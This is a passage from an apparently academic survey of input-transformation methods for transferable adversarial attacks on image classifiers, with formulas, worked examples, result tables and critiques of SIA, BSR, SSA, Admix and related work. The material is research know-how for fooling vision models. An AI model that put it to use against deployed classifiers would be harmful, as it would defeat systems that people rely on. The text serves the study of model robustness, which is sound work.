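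The left side is what each copy contributes to the sum, so the sum is $G(x)$ with no blur. If a dog's ear moves five pixels to the right, the gradient on the ear moves with it, and moving it back restores the original. The approximation instead requires the gradient to stay in place when the ear moves. Perfect shift invariance would therefore make TIM's 225 copies useless, much as perfect intensity invariance would make SIM's five copies useless. TIM is more accurately described as a way of smoothing the gradient, and the reason to use it is its results.

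TIM works well against defences. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raised MI-FGSM's success on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 20.5% to 35.8%. When TIM was combined with DIM, success on the same victim was 46.9% with a Gaussian kernel, which gives less weight to larger shifts, and 32.6% with a uniform kernel. Success rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 and then levelled off.

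### Several sizes in one step

TIM also changes how much resizing an attack can use. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* that DIM gives the surrogate a larger image than usual, which limits how far the size can vary. At every step, their first method, RDIM, pads the enlarged image to a much bigger canvas and then shrinks the canvas to 299 by 299 pixels. If the canvas is 500 pixels wide and the random size is 400, the picture ends up about 239 pixels wide with an empty border.

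The diversity-ensemble method (DEM) makes five versions of the image, with canvas sizes of 340, 380, 420, 460 and 500 pixels. The surrogate processes all five, and DEM averages their category scores before calculating a single loss. The gradient of that loss passes back through all five versions, so a step takes about as much computation as in SIM.

Larger canvases reduced the success of RDIM examples without TIM, but increased it with TIM, up to a canvas of about 520 pixels. Zou and colleagues noticed that the gradients of resized images contain horizontal and vertical stripes of zeros, and that blurring changes a striped image little. They infer that the stripes protect information that TIM would otherwise blur away. Most of the direct support for this explanation is example pictures, so it is less certain than the success rates.

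Zou and colleagues tested DEM with TIM against a combination of SIM, DIM and TIM, using four surrogates and six defences. Both attacks used five copies, and DEM with TIM had the higher success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate against the adversarially trained Inception-v3 was 70.1%, compared with 48.4% for the SIM combination. Large changes of size were therefore more effective than dimming against these defences, at least when combined with TIM's blur. Zou and colleagues got their best average, 93%, by using four surrogates together and steps as large as the whole perturbation budget.

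### Mixing in another image

The transformations above use only the image under attack. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) also uses a photograph from another category. The idea comes from mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels. In an attack, plain mixup reduced MI-FGSM's success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and hardly helped on other models. Admix therefore adds only a small share of the second image and keeps the original label.

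At each step, Admix picks $m_2 = 3$ photographs $x'$ from other categories, adds 20% of each to the current image and makes $m_1 = 5$ progressively dimmed copies of each mixture. It then averages the 15 gradients:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m_1 m_2} \sum_{x'} \sum_{i=0}^{m_1 - 1} \nabla_x J\!\left(\frac{x + \eta x'}{2^i}, y\right), \qquad \eta = 0.2$$

Mixing a pixel value of 200 with one of 50 gives 210, and the half-intensity copy has 105. The second photograph is treated as a constant, so no gradient is calculated for it. It affects the result by changing the image at which the surrogate's gradient is calculated.

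If the mixing strength $\eta$ is zero, $x'$ disappears from the formula. The inner sum is then the same for all three photographs, and adding three equal sums and dividing by $m_2 = 3$ leaves

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{m_1} \sum_{i=0}^{m_1 - 1} \nabla_x J\!\left(\frac{x}{2^i}, y\right)$$

which is SIM. An Admix score therefore includes whatever dimming contributes. Wang, He and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

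| Attack | Gradients per step | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| TIM | 1 | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| DIM | 1 | 64.3% | 19.9% |
| SIM | 5 | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 39.0% |

Mixing raises SIM's success rate on Inception-v4 by 13 percentage points, but it uses three times as many gradients, so some of the gain may come from averaging over more of them. TIM helps little against the undefended model, but it beats DIM against the defended one.

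The table also casts doubt on the size of SIM's lead over DIM. Between the same two Inception networks, SIM led DIM by 28 points in Wang, Ying and colleagues' comparison, but by only about five here. With a 101-layer ResNet as the surrogate, DIM finished slightly ahead of SIM on the three other ordinary networks, using a fifth as many gradients. SIM kept a clear lead on adversarially trained victim models.

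### Changing the frequency spectrum

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas and contours, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its strength, and the inverse transform (IDCT) recovers the image exactly from these coefficients.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, use this to build the spectrum simulation attack (SSA, which some papers call SSM). SSA adds random noise $\xi$ to the image, multiplies every coefficient by its own random factor and converts the result back:

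$$T(x) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x + \xi) \odot M\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factors in $M$ lie between $1 - \rho$ and $1 + \rho$, so they range from 0.5 to 1.5 with the usual $\rho = 0.5$. If every factor were the same and there were no noise, SSA would multiply the whole image by that factor, as SIM does. Instead, SSA scales the intensity of each frequency separately.

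To carry the gradient back to the original image, the attack takes the DCT of the gradient at the transformed image, multiplies it by the same $M$ and converts it back. For example, a two-pixel image with values of 120 and 80 has an average of 100, and each pixel differs from it by 20. If the random factors are 1.2 for the average and 0.5 for the difference, the new average is 120 and the new difference is 10, which gives values of 130 and 110. If the gradient at this new image is 0.03 and −0.01, its average of 0.01 becomes 0.012 and its difference of 0.02 becomes 0.01, so the original pixels receive 0.022 and 0.002. The second entry has changed sign, so the attack will raise that pixel instead of lowering it.

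Long and colleagues chose frequencies because they believed models differ more in the frequencies they use than in the image regions they rely on. They calculated how strongly each model's loss responds to each DCT coefficient and found clearly different patterns. The average pattern for SSA's copies covered most of the other models' patterns, while the averages for SIM's and Admix's copies did not. This comparison is visual, and covering another model's pattern does not guarantee that an attack will fool that model. They also found that the method works poorly if it splits the image into small blocks before the DCT, so SSA transforms the whole image. Researchers have since used SSA in attacks on multimodal chatbots.

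### Resized copies at several positions

DIM leaves the main object near its original position, because its canvas is at most 31 pixels wider than the picture. In 2025, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, argued that attacks should make more use of a model's ability to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Their attack, SID (Spatial Invariance Diversity), makes 20 copies per step. Copy $n$ has its width and height multiplied by

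$$1 - 0.1 \cdot \frac{n}{20}$$

The copies shrink gradually from 99.5% to 90% of the original size. SID places each one at a random position in a frame of the original size and flips some horizontally. At 90%, a 299-pixel image is about 269 pixels wide and can move by up to 30 pixels, so the range is not much wider than DIM's. SID differs more from DIM in averaging 20 copies at every step.

SID also divides the image into four blocks and blends a miniature of the whole image into each block with probability 0.5. The blend either mixes the pixel values equally or combines the block's coarse detail with the miniature's fine detail. This puts extra copies of the object in new places. When Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately, the blending helped more on ordinary victim models, and the resized copies helped more on adversarially trained ones.

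SSA and SIA also used 20 copies per step, which makes these comparisons fairer than most. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SID reached 97.3% on Inception-v4, SIA 95.2% and SSA 88.1%. The gaps were wider on harder victims such as a vision transformer, where SID reached 58.1%, SIA 46.4% and SSA 39.2%. Across five surrogates and three adversarially trained victims, SID led SIA by an average of 16.8 percentage points.

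### Resizing and targeted attacks

All the success rates so far are for untargeted attacks, and a transformation that works well in those may do little for targeted ones. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the main transformations in targeted attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 14 victim models. Each of the 1,000 images had an assigned target label, and each attack ran for 900 steps with momentum and a small TIM blur.

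| Transformation added | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Admix | 2.1% |
| SIM | 4.4% |
| SSA | 19.8% |
| DIM | 22.4% |
| Simple resizing over a wide range | 58.0% |
| S4ST | 83.0% |

The S4ST paper uses "scaling" to mean resizing, which is its central transformation. S4ST picks a random factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. It shrinks and pads the image if the factor is below 1, and crops out a patch and enlarges it to the original size if the factor is above 1. SIM, which scales intensity instead, was among the weakest methods in the paper's test despite its strong results in untargeted attacks. The test allowed SSA only one copy per step and ran Admix with five photographs but without its usual dimming, so neither score reflects the method at full strength.

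DIM's low score seems to come mostly from its conservative settings. A wider range of sizes raised it from 22.4% to 36.6%, and a combination of DIM and RDIM that both enlarged and shrank the picture reached 56.8%. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to training. Developers routinely crop and resize training photographs, so most models learn to recognise objects at many sizes, and an attack that works at many sizes exploits this shared ability.

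The team also devised two measures for choosing transformations using only the surrogate, without testing on any victim. One of these, self-alignment, estimates how useful a single transformation will be. The researchers start with adversarial examples from an ordinary attack, which fool the surrogate completely but barely affect other models. The surrogate's feature vectors for these images are far from those for the clean images. The researchers then transform the adversarial images, feed them to the surrogate again and check whether the features move back toward the clean ones. For each of 1,000 images, they find the 100 images with the most similar features, once using the clean set and once using the transformed adversarial set, and measure how much the two lists overlap.

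A large overlap means that the transformation has undone much of the attack. The surrogate then behaves more like a victim that the example has not yet fooled, which makes it a better model to attack. This reasoning holds only if different models represent clean images in similar ways. On clean images, the overlap between the surrogate and the victims was 0.42, while the overlap between the surrogate's own clean and adversarial features was 0.10. Among the basic transformations, resizing restored the features best and over the widest range of strengths. It also performed best in the full attacks, followed by shearing at 48.8%.

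Self-transferability helps decide which transformations to combine. It measures how well targeted examples made with various complex attacks work on the surrogate itself when a basic transformation, such as a rotation, is placed in front of it as a makeshift defence. The score is the increase in the target label's probability compared with the clean image. If the same attacks score well against both rotation and resizing, the two transformations probably test for much the same thing, and using both adds little. Geometric transformations overlapped heavily in this sense but had little in common with colour changes.

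S4ST therefore combines resizing with random flips and changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Adding these to its basic resizing raised the average from 58.2% to 76.8%, and resizing six blocks of the image separately brought it to 83.0%. The researchers also used self-transferability to tune the settings on 50 images.

S4ST's success rate varied widely between victim models, from 92.3% on convolutional networks to 73.8% on vision transformers. On the most strongly defended of four adversarially trained models, only 2.2% of examples produced the target label, although 31.0% of the images that the model had classified correctly were now misclassified.

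### Assumptions and costs

The table gives the usual settings of each attack. For S4ST, it gives the single-copy version behind the 83.0% result.

| Attack | Property assumed of the model | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Recognises objects at slightly different sizes and positions | 1 |
| TIM | Has a gradient that stays in place when the image shifts | 1, then a blur |
| DEM | Recognises objects at clearly different sizes | 1 combined gradient through 5 copies |
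| SIM | Has a similar loss on dimmed images | 5 |
| Admix | Tolerates dimming and a faint second image | 15 |
| SSA | Tolerates noise and altered frequencies | 20 |
| SID | Recognises shrunken, flipped and repeated objects anywhere in the frame | 20 |
| S4ST | Recognises objects at very different sizes and in altered colours | 1 |

These differences in computation make the attacks harder to rank, because authors often compare a new attack that uses 15 or 20 gradients with a version of DIM that uses one. Zhou and colleagues also ran DIM with 20 copies per step, and SID's resized copies still did better than DIM's, even without the blending. But independent researchers have found that DIM beats its successors when all the attacks use the same amount of computation.

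## The structure-invariant attack: a different transformation for each block

The structure-invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image into nine blocks and gives each block its own randomly chosen change, whereas SIM dims the whole image and DIM resizes it. One copy might have its top left corner upside down, its centre dimmed and its bottom right corner blurred, but every block stays in its place. Xiaosen Wang, Zeliang Zhang and Jianping Zhang presented the attack at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2023, in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*.

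### Larger changes and better transfer

The idea came from a pattern among earlier attacks: the ones that transferred best also seemed to change the image most. To check this, Wang, Zhang and Zhang took 1,000 images and measured how far each attack's transformed copies were from the originals. Their measure was LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images through the internal features of a trained network. At each position $(h, w)$ in each layer $l$, the network produces a list of features, $z$ for the original and $\hat{z}$ for the copy. LPIPS adds up the distances between them and divides by the height $H$ times the width $W$:

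$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{H \times W} \sum_{l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert z^{l}_{h,w} - \hat{z}^{l}_{h,w} \rVert_2$$

Despite the word "similarity" in the name, a higher value means that the images differ more. The researchers also computed adversarial examples with each attack on ResNet-18 and tested them on Inception-v3:

| Attack | LPIPS | Success on Inception-v3 | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
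| TIM | 0.25 | 57.4% | 1 |
| DIM | 0.43 | 77.6% | 1 |
| SIM | 0.48 | 79.3% | 5 |
| SSA | 0.54 | 80.6% | 20 |
| Admix | 0.73 | 83.6% | 15 |

The five attacks rank in the same order by LPIPS and by success rate. Two unrelated rankings of five items would match only once in 120 times, so this is probably not a coincidence, but it is weak evidence that larger changes cause better transfer. The attacks with higher LPIPS values also tend to average more gradients, which could account for some of their success. TIM's LPIPS value describes shifted images that the surrogate never receives. The other four attacks have success rates within six percentage points of one another, and the comparison covers only one surrogate and one victim.

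From this pattern, Wang, Zhang and Zhang drew the general assumption that more diverse copies give better transfer, as long as the transformation does not destroy the meaning of the image. However, LPIPS measures how far a copy is from the original, not how much the copies differ from one another. Twenty upside-down copies would all be far from the original, but the surrogate would return the same gradient 20 times. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Even copies that look different to a person can produce nearly the same response in the surrogate's early layers, and their gradients may then add little to one another.

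### What "structure" means

The assumption needs a limit on how far a transformation can go, since random noise would differ from the original more than any dimmed or resized photograph. Wang, Zhang and Zhang's limit is that a transformation must preserve the image's structure. They divide the image into $s \times s$ blocks, call the centre of each block an anchor point, and define the structure as the positions of the anchor points relative to one another. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the body should be between the head and the tail, and the legs under the body.

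The structure-invariant attack paper introduces the idea of transforming each block differently with intensity scaling, which SIM uses. If a patch of sky has a value of 200 throughout, SIM dims it all equally. With a separate factor for each block, say 0.9 and 0.3, one part of the sky becomes 180 and the part next to it 60, with a hard edge between them that was not in the photograph. The copy looks much stranger than SIM's, but a person can still tell what it shows.

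The definition restricts only the positions of the blocks, so painting all nine blocks black would preserve the structure. If the whole image counts as one block, any transformation is structure-invariant, because there is only one anchor point. Positions inside a block can also change freely, so a dog's ears may end up below its eyes. The definition therefore can't by itself explain why a classifier would still recognise the copies, and much depends on how mild the operations are. Lin and colleagues measured how dimming affected the loss of several classifiers before they built SIM on it, whereas Wang, Zhang and Zhang argue from the definition and example pictures that both people and models can recognise the altered images.

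*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) extends the attack to hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths at each pixel instead of three colours. It divides each image into $a \times a$ blocks in space and $b$ blocks along the spectrum, so two groups of wavelengths from the same place can undergo different operations.

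### The ten operations

Wang, Zhang and Zhang call the transformation SIT (structure-invariant transformation), and SIA is the attack that uses it. SIT splits the image at random into three rows and three columns, then randomly picks one of ten operations for each block. The last column of this table, derived from the chain rule, shows how each operation affects the gradient as it passes back to the original pixels.

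| Operation | Change to the block | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | Moves the rows by a random distance; rows that leave at one edge re-enter at the other | Moves back by the same distance |
| Horizontal shift | Does the same with the columns | Moves back by the same distance |
| Vertical flip | Exchanges top and bottom | Flips back |
| Horizontal flip | Exchanges left and right | Flips back |
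| Rotation | Turns the block by 180 degrees | Turns back |
| Intensity scaling | Multiplies all values by one random factor between 0 and 1 | Shrinks by the same factor |
| Noise | Adds a random amount to each value and cuts off the result at the maximum | Stays the same, or becomes zero where the value was cut off |
| Resizing | Shrinks the block to a random size and enlarges it again | Spreads over neighbouring pixels |
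| Frequency change | Removes the highest 40% of frequencies | Loses the same frequencies |
| Dropout | Sets a random 10% of the pixels to 0 | Becomes zero at those pixels |

The first five operations only rearrange the pixels within a block. The rotation is always 180 degrees because a smaller turn would push the corners out of the block and lose pixels. The other five operations change the pixel values. Resizing has a different effect here than in DIM because the block returns to its original size, so the objects in it stay the same size and lose only some fine detail.

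The noise can be severe. According to the paper's appendix, the random amounts range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the brightest possible value. A pixel at 200 out of 255 would then reach the maximum about 78% of the time, so bright areas would turn mostly white and contribute little to the gradient.

Ten choices for each of nine blocks give a billion combinations, before counting the random distances and factors. No operation is designed to leave a block unchanged, so the surrogate practically never receives the unaltered image, which Wang, Ying and colleagues suspected of encouraging overfitting. SIT resembles AutoAugment, a training technique that searches for good combinations of image transformations for each dataset, but SIT draws its operations at random instead.

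### One step of the attack

At each step, SIA uses SIT to make 20 transformed copies of the current image, averages their gradients and applies the usual momentum update. With the common settings, which SIA uses, the ten steps can at most reach the perturbation budget, so the algorithm does not check it separately.

To return a gradient to the original pixels, the attack has to reverse the path of each pixel value through its block. With the random draws fixed, an operation on block $b$ multiplies the block's values $x_b$ by a matrix $A_b$ and may add a constant $r_b$:

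$$T_b(x_b) = A_b \, x_b + r_b$$

Each entry of $A_b$ gives the weight of one original value in one new value. If $g_b$ is the surrogate's gradient for the transformed block, the gradient for the original block is

$$\nabla_{x_b} J = A_b^{\top} g_b$$

The transposed matrix $A_b^{\top}$ applies the same weights in the opposite direction. For a flip, it flips the gradient back, and for dimming by half, it halves the gradient. The cut-off in the noise operation acts as a zero weight for any value it limits. The blocks are still not independent, because the surrogate processes the whole copy at once, so $g_b$ depends on all nine blocks.

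Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, divided into a left and a right block of two. The attack makes two copies. In the first, it flips the left block and halves the intensity of the right one. In the second, it reduces the left block to a quarter of its intensity and shifts the right one by a pixel, so that its two values swap places.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
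| Current image | 200 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Copy 1 | 40 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| Gradient at copy 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| The same, mapped back | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.005 |
| Copy 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Gradient at copy 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| The same, mapped back | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average of the mapped gradients | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 | −0.0125 |
| Image after the first step | 198.4 | 41.6 | 101.6 | 58.4 |

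In copy 1, the value 200 has moved to position 2, where the gradient is −0.03, and flipping the gradient returns the −0.03 to position 1. The right block stays in order, but its gradients are halved, as they are for SIM's half-intensity copy. If the attack did not map the gradients back, as ARES does not for SIM, position 1 would receive 0.02 and 0.04, and the attack would raise the value there instead of lowering it.

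Twenty copies at each of ten steps require 200 gradient calculations, compared with 10 for plain MI-FGSM. Wang, Zhang and Zhang tried from 1 to 30 copies per step and found that the attack succeeded least often with one copy, improved up to 20 and then stayed level. They attribute this to noise in the gradient, since each random copy gives a gradient in a somewhat different direction. If those differences were independent, averaging 20 gradients would reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

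### Results on undefended models

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different category, that all eight models classified correctly before the attack. The paper's text names only seven of the models: five convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet) and two transformers (the vision transformer, ViT, and Swin, which mainly relates each patch to its neighbours). Each model served in turn as the only surrogate, and the success rate was the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassified.

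Wang, Zhang and Zhang compared SIA with TIM, DIM, DEM, Admix and SSA, all built into MI-FGSM. SIA beat the best of these on every model, by 14.3 percentage points on average and by at least 2.8. The second-best method was usually SSA, which, like SIA, calculates 20 gradients per step, so extra computation is unlikely to explain most of SIA's lead. The experiment did not include SIM, and the most similar method tested was Admix, which includes SIM's dimmed copies.

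Some other results count against the assumption that more diverse copies improve transfer. With a transformer as the surrogate, DIM transferred better than Admix, even though Admix's copies differ far more from the original (0.73 against 0.43 for DIM) and Admix uses 15 times as many gradients. When the researchers used both transformers together as surrogates, DIM and DEM beat Admix and SSA. Admix's copies may lose too much of their meaning for a transformer, which the assumption allows for. But without a measure of how much meaning a copy has lost, this explanation would fit almost any exception.

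Attacks also transferred poorly between the two transformers, ViT and Swin. Examples made on Swin fooled the convolutional networks more often than they fooled ViT.

The highest success rates come from attacking several surrogates at once. Examples computed on all the convolutional networks together fooled ViT 94.9% of the time and Swin 99.3%. When the researchers also made examples on the transformers and tested them on the convolutional networks, SIA's success rate was at least 88.3% on every model, and it beat the next-best attack by 6.5 points.

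Much of the 94.9% on ViT probably comes from the additional surrogates. In Zhou and colleagues' later test, with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, SIA's success rate on a vision transformer was less than half as high. The two tests differ in other ways too, but every attack in Wang, Zhang and Zhang's comparison transferred better from several surrogates than from one. Additional surrogates also require more computation. With five networks, processing 200 copies of each image takes 1,000 network passes.

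SIA can also be combined with techniques that change how the gradient passes through the surrogate. SGM gives more weight to the gradient through a ResNet's shortcut connections, and LinBP ignores the way ReLU units block part of the gradient. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, adding SGM raised SIA's average success rate by 3.3 points, and adding LinBP raised it by 3.6. SIA alone already reached 92.1% from this surrogate, so there was little room for a larger gain.

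### Removing operations one at a time

The 92.1% is an average over the seven other models, and Wang, Zhang and Zhang used it as the baseline for a series of ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see how much it contributes. When they left out one operation and kept the other nine, the average fell only slightly:

| Operation removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 92.1% |
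| Dropout | 90.7% |
| Noise | 90.6% |
| Resizing | 90.2% |
| Horizontal shift | 90.1% |
| Vertical flip | 90.1% |
| Intensity scaling | 90.1% |
| Frequency change | 90.1% |
| Vertical shift | 89.7% |
| Horizontal flip | 88.4% |
| Rotation | 88.3% |

They conclude that every operation helps. Removing any one of them lowers the score, but only slightly, and all ten comparisons use the same 92.1% baseline. SIA is random, so if that baseline were a point too high by chance, every operation would look a point more useful than it is. Horizontal flips and rotation are the most likely to matter individually, since removing either one lowers the score by nearly four points. Removing intensity scaling lowers it by two points, so SIA does not depend much on dimming.

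Using only one or two operations made a much larger difference. The frequency change was the weakest single operation, reaching 67.3% when the attack applied it to every block. Plain MI-FGSM reached 59.7%, though with one gradient per step instead of 20. Combining any two operations improved on using one.

The frequency change may have done worst because it makes the copies so similar. It always removes the same share of frequencies, so the 20 copies differ only in where the image is cut into blocks. A flip has no random strength either, but moving the cuts changes where each pixel lands. If this is the reason, variety among the copies matters more than their distance from the original, which is what LPIPS measures.

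Later comparisons do not always use all ten operations. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), for example, ran SIA with seven. Removing one operation lowers SIA's results by a few points at most, but the ablations do not cover removing three at once, so such a comparison may understate the attack's strength.

### Whether the blocks matter, and whether structure does

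To find out whether the blocks were necessary, Wang, Zhang and Zhang tested a version of SIA without them. It applies randomly chosen operations to the whole image nine times, to match the nine blocks. This version beat MI-FGSM, but the normal SIA was consistently better.

SIA may have won this comparison partly because the other version damaged its copies more. SIA applies one operation to each pixel. If the other version applies its nine operations one after another, as the description suggests, each pixel goes through all nine. With equal chances for every operation, about 61% of those copies would be dimmed at least once, and the same share would have noise added at least once. About half would end up upside down, because a vertical flip or a rotation turns the whole picture over.

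The experiment on the number of blocks gives a better comparison. SIA applies one operation to the whole image when $s = 1$, since the image is a single block, and one operation to each of nine blocks when $s = 3$. Each pixel goes through one operation in both cases, and the number of copies is the same. Success rose as $s$ went from 1 to 3, which is good evidence that treating parts of the image differently helps. The S4ST attack also gained from resizing blocks separately, which independently supports this conclusion.

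SIA's success declined slightly with $s = 4$ and $s = 5$. Wang, Zhang and Zhang attribute this to the copies, which became still more diverse but also made the gradient noisier. It might equally be that smaller blocks make the image harder to recognise. With 25 blocks ($s = 5$), the average block covers 4% of the image, and flipping or shifting so many small pieces breaks up most of the outlines.

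None of these experiments tests whether preserving the structure matters. A direct test would use the same grid and the same ten operations but let the blocks change places. If the attack succeeded less often, the relative positions of the blocks would be important, and if it succeeded more often, keeping them in place would be an unnecessary restriction. Some later papers, including *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), describe SIA as an attack that shuffles blocks, but SIA moves pixels within a block and never moves the blocks themselves.

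## Later block methods and explanations of why transformations help

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR), unlike SIA, moves the blocks out of place. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Kunyu Wang, Xuanran He and colleagues (2023) cut the image at random into two rows and two columns, put the four blocks back in a random order and rotate each one by a random angle of up to 24 degrees in either direction. A dog's head may end up below its paws and slightly tilted. Corners that leave the frame are lost, and black fills the gaps.

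The attack makes 20 such copies at each step, so it computes 20 gradients, the same number as SIA. Like SIA, it maps each gradient back to the original pixels before averaging, which here includes returning each block's part of the gradient to the block's original position.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 96.2% of BSR's examples fooled Inception-v4, compared with 82.2% of Admix's. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the rates were 55.0% for BSR and 38.7% for Admix. The comparison did not include SIA.

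### Whether the layout matters

Xiaosen Wang co-wrote both the SIA and BSR papers, which came out within months of each other. SIA preserves the layout of the image, while BSR breaks it up with the aim of changing which parts of the image the surrogate relies on.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, BSR did slightly better than SIA on all seven undefended victim models and all five defences. If preserving the layout were essential, BSR should have done clearly worse. But the two attacks also use different block sizes and transform the blocks differently, so this comparison alone can't settle the question.

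One experiment in the BSR paper comes closer to a direct test. Kunyu Wang and colleagues ran the attack with rotation only, which leaves every block in its place, and then with both rotation and shuffling. Adding shuffling improved transfer from Inception-v3 to six other models, so keeping the layout lowered the success rate, at least in this attack.

SIA's case for keeping blocks in place can reasonably be defended against BSR's results. Four large blocks still preserve much of the layout, since a dog's whole face may fit inside one of them, and Inception-v3 classified about 86.8% of BSR's copies correctly. Success fell when the grid became finer than three by three, as expected if the arrangement of smaller parts matters. Small rotations also provide little variety by themselves, so shuffling may give BSR the variety that SIA already gets from its ten operations. In SIA, shuffling might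 only make the image harder to recognise. But this defence changes the claim to one about whether the surrogate can still recognise the image, and keeping the blocks in place is only one way to preserve that ability.

The type of surrogate may matter too, because all four of BSR's surrogates were convolutional. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Qinliang Lin, Cheng Luo and colleagues filled whole images with copies of a single patch from a photograph. ResNet-50 recognised more of these images than DeiT-B, a vision transformer. When they instead blurred some of the patches without changing the layout, ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy than DeiT-B. A convolutional surrogate can apparently recognise an object from scattered local details, which would explain why it tolerates BSR's shuffling. A transformer surrogate might not tolerate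 it, so SIA's rule could be more useful there.

### Warping the image

Lin, Luo and colleagues instead concluded from these tests that convolutional networks overfit to local patterns, so an attack should keep changing the local details while leaving the overall picture recognisable. Their attack, DeCoWA, does this by bending the image.

It begins with a set of control points $O$ on the image and shifts them by small random amounts $\xi$, to $O + \xi$. A thin-plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, then works out how far every other pixel should move, so that pixels near a control point roughly follow it. Some random shifts distort the picture badly. The attack therefore corrects them once before using them, with a step of size β:

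$$\hat{\xi} = \xi - \beta \cdot \nabla_{\xi} J(T(x_t; \xi), y)$$

This gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the control points move, and the minus sign moves them towards a lower loss. If pushing one point to the right makes the dog harder to recognise, the correction pushes it to the left. The attack then warps the image again using $\hat{\xi}$, calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels and averages it over $N$ warps. Each warp requires one gradient for the control points and another for the pixels, so a step requires $2N$ gradients.

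Qinliang Lin and colleagues present the correction as a way to protect the meaning of the image, but it also affects the attack. The image being warped is already adversarial, so a warp that lowers the loss partly undoes the attack, and the next update has to overcome that. S4ST's self-alignment measure favours transformations for a similar reason.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DeCoWA reduced the average accuracy of eight transformers from 93.7% to 22.0%, compared with 28.8% for SSA and 47.8% for SIM. However, SIA and BSR later beat DeCoWA on three of the four transformers in the benchmark, so warping has no clear advantage for transferring attacks between convolutional networks and transformers.

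*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* argues against bending images at all. Its transformation changes the perspective, as if the camera had moved, so straight lines stay straight. This takes eight parameters, compared with 18 for a thin-plate warp with nine control points and far more for elastic deformation, which can move every pixel separately before smoothing the result. Yet with attacks crafted on ResNet-50, elastic deformation's best success rate was below 70%, more than ten percentage points behind the perspective change, even after a search for the best strength. This suggests that freedom to vary the image isn't all that matters, and the paper attributes the gap to damage to lines and shapes. Neither the thin-plate warp nor elastic deformation had DeCoWA's correction, so the result doesn't count against warping in general.

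### Masking, learned sequences and operator perturbation

*MaskBlock* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) hides part of the image instead of rearranging it. The attack divides the image into square blocks, blacks out one block in each copy and sums the gradients, one per masked copy. The paper describes choosing the block at random, but its formula uses the same interval for rows and columns, so it reaches only the blocks on the diagonal, which are 4 of the 16 in a four-by-four grid.

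In their tests, which used I-FGSM without momentum, MaskBlock raised the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to GoogLeNet, from 64.9% to 81.8%. The improvement was much smaller in the later benchmark, where MaskBlock averaged 41.8% and plain MI-FGSM 38.3%. Kunyu Wang and colleagues had rejected masking for BSR because a hidden block yields no useful gradient.

SIA chooses its operations with fixed probabilities, while L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, adjusts them during the attack. At each step, L2T draws $L$ sequences of $K$ operations from a pool. One sequence might rotate the image, dim it and then resize it. The attack averages the gradients from the $L$ resulting copies to update the image, then uses gradient ascent to update the probabilities before the next draw. Each step requires at least $L$ gradient computations.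 L2T updates the probabilities because the most useful operations may change as the adversarial image changes.

OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) combines transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial image. One copy might be flipped after a little noise is added, and another dimmed after different noise. The attack averages over many such combinations and computes one gradient for each. It had by far the highest average in the benchmark, 91.2%, with L2T next among the transformation attacks at 76.4%. Without a comparison at an equal number of gradients, it is hard to judge how much of that lead comes from the design.

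### What a transferable gradient needs

A perturbation computed on one model works on another only if it also raises the second model's loss. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Yang and colleagues were the first to analyze transfer theoretically, in 2021. They derived a lower bound on transferability that depends on how similar the two models' gradients are and how smooth the models are.

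A simpler calculation shows how these two quantities work together. Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate and the victim at the same image, and let θ be the angle between them. Suppose that the victim's gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. A step of length $r$ in the direction of $g_s$ then changes the victim's loss by at least

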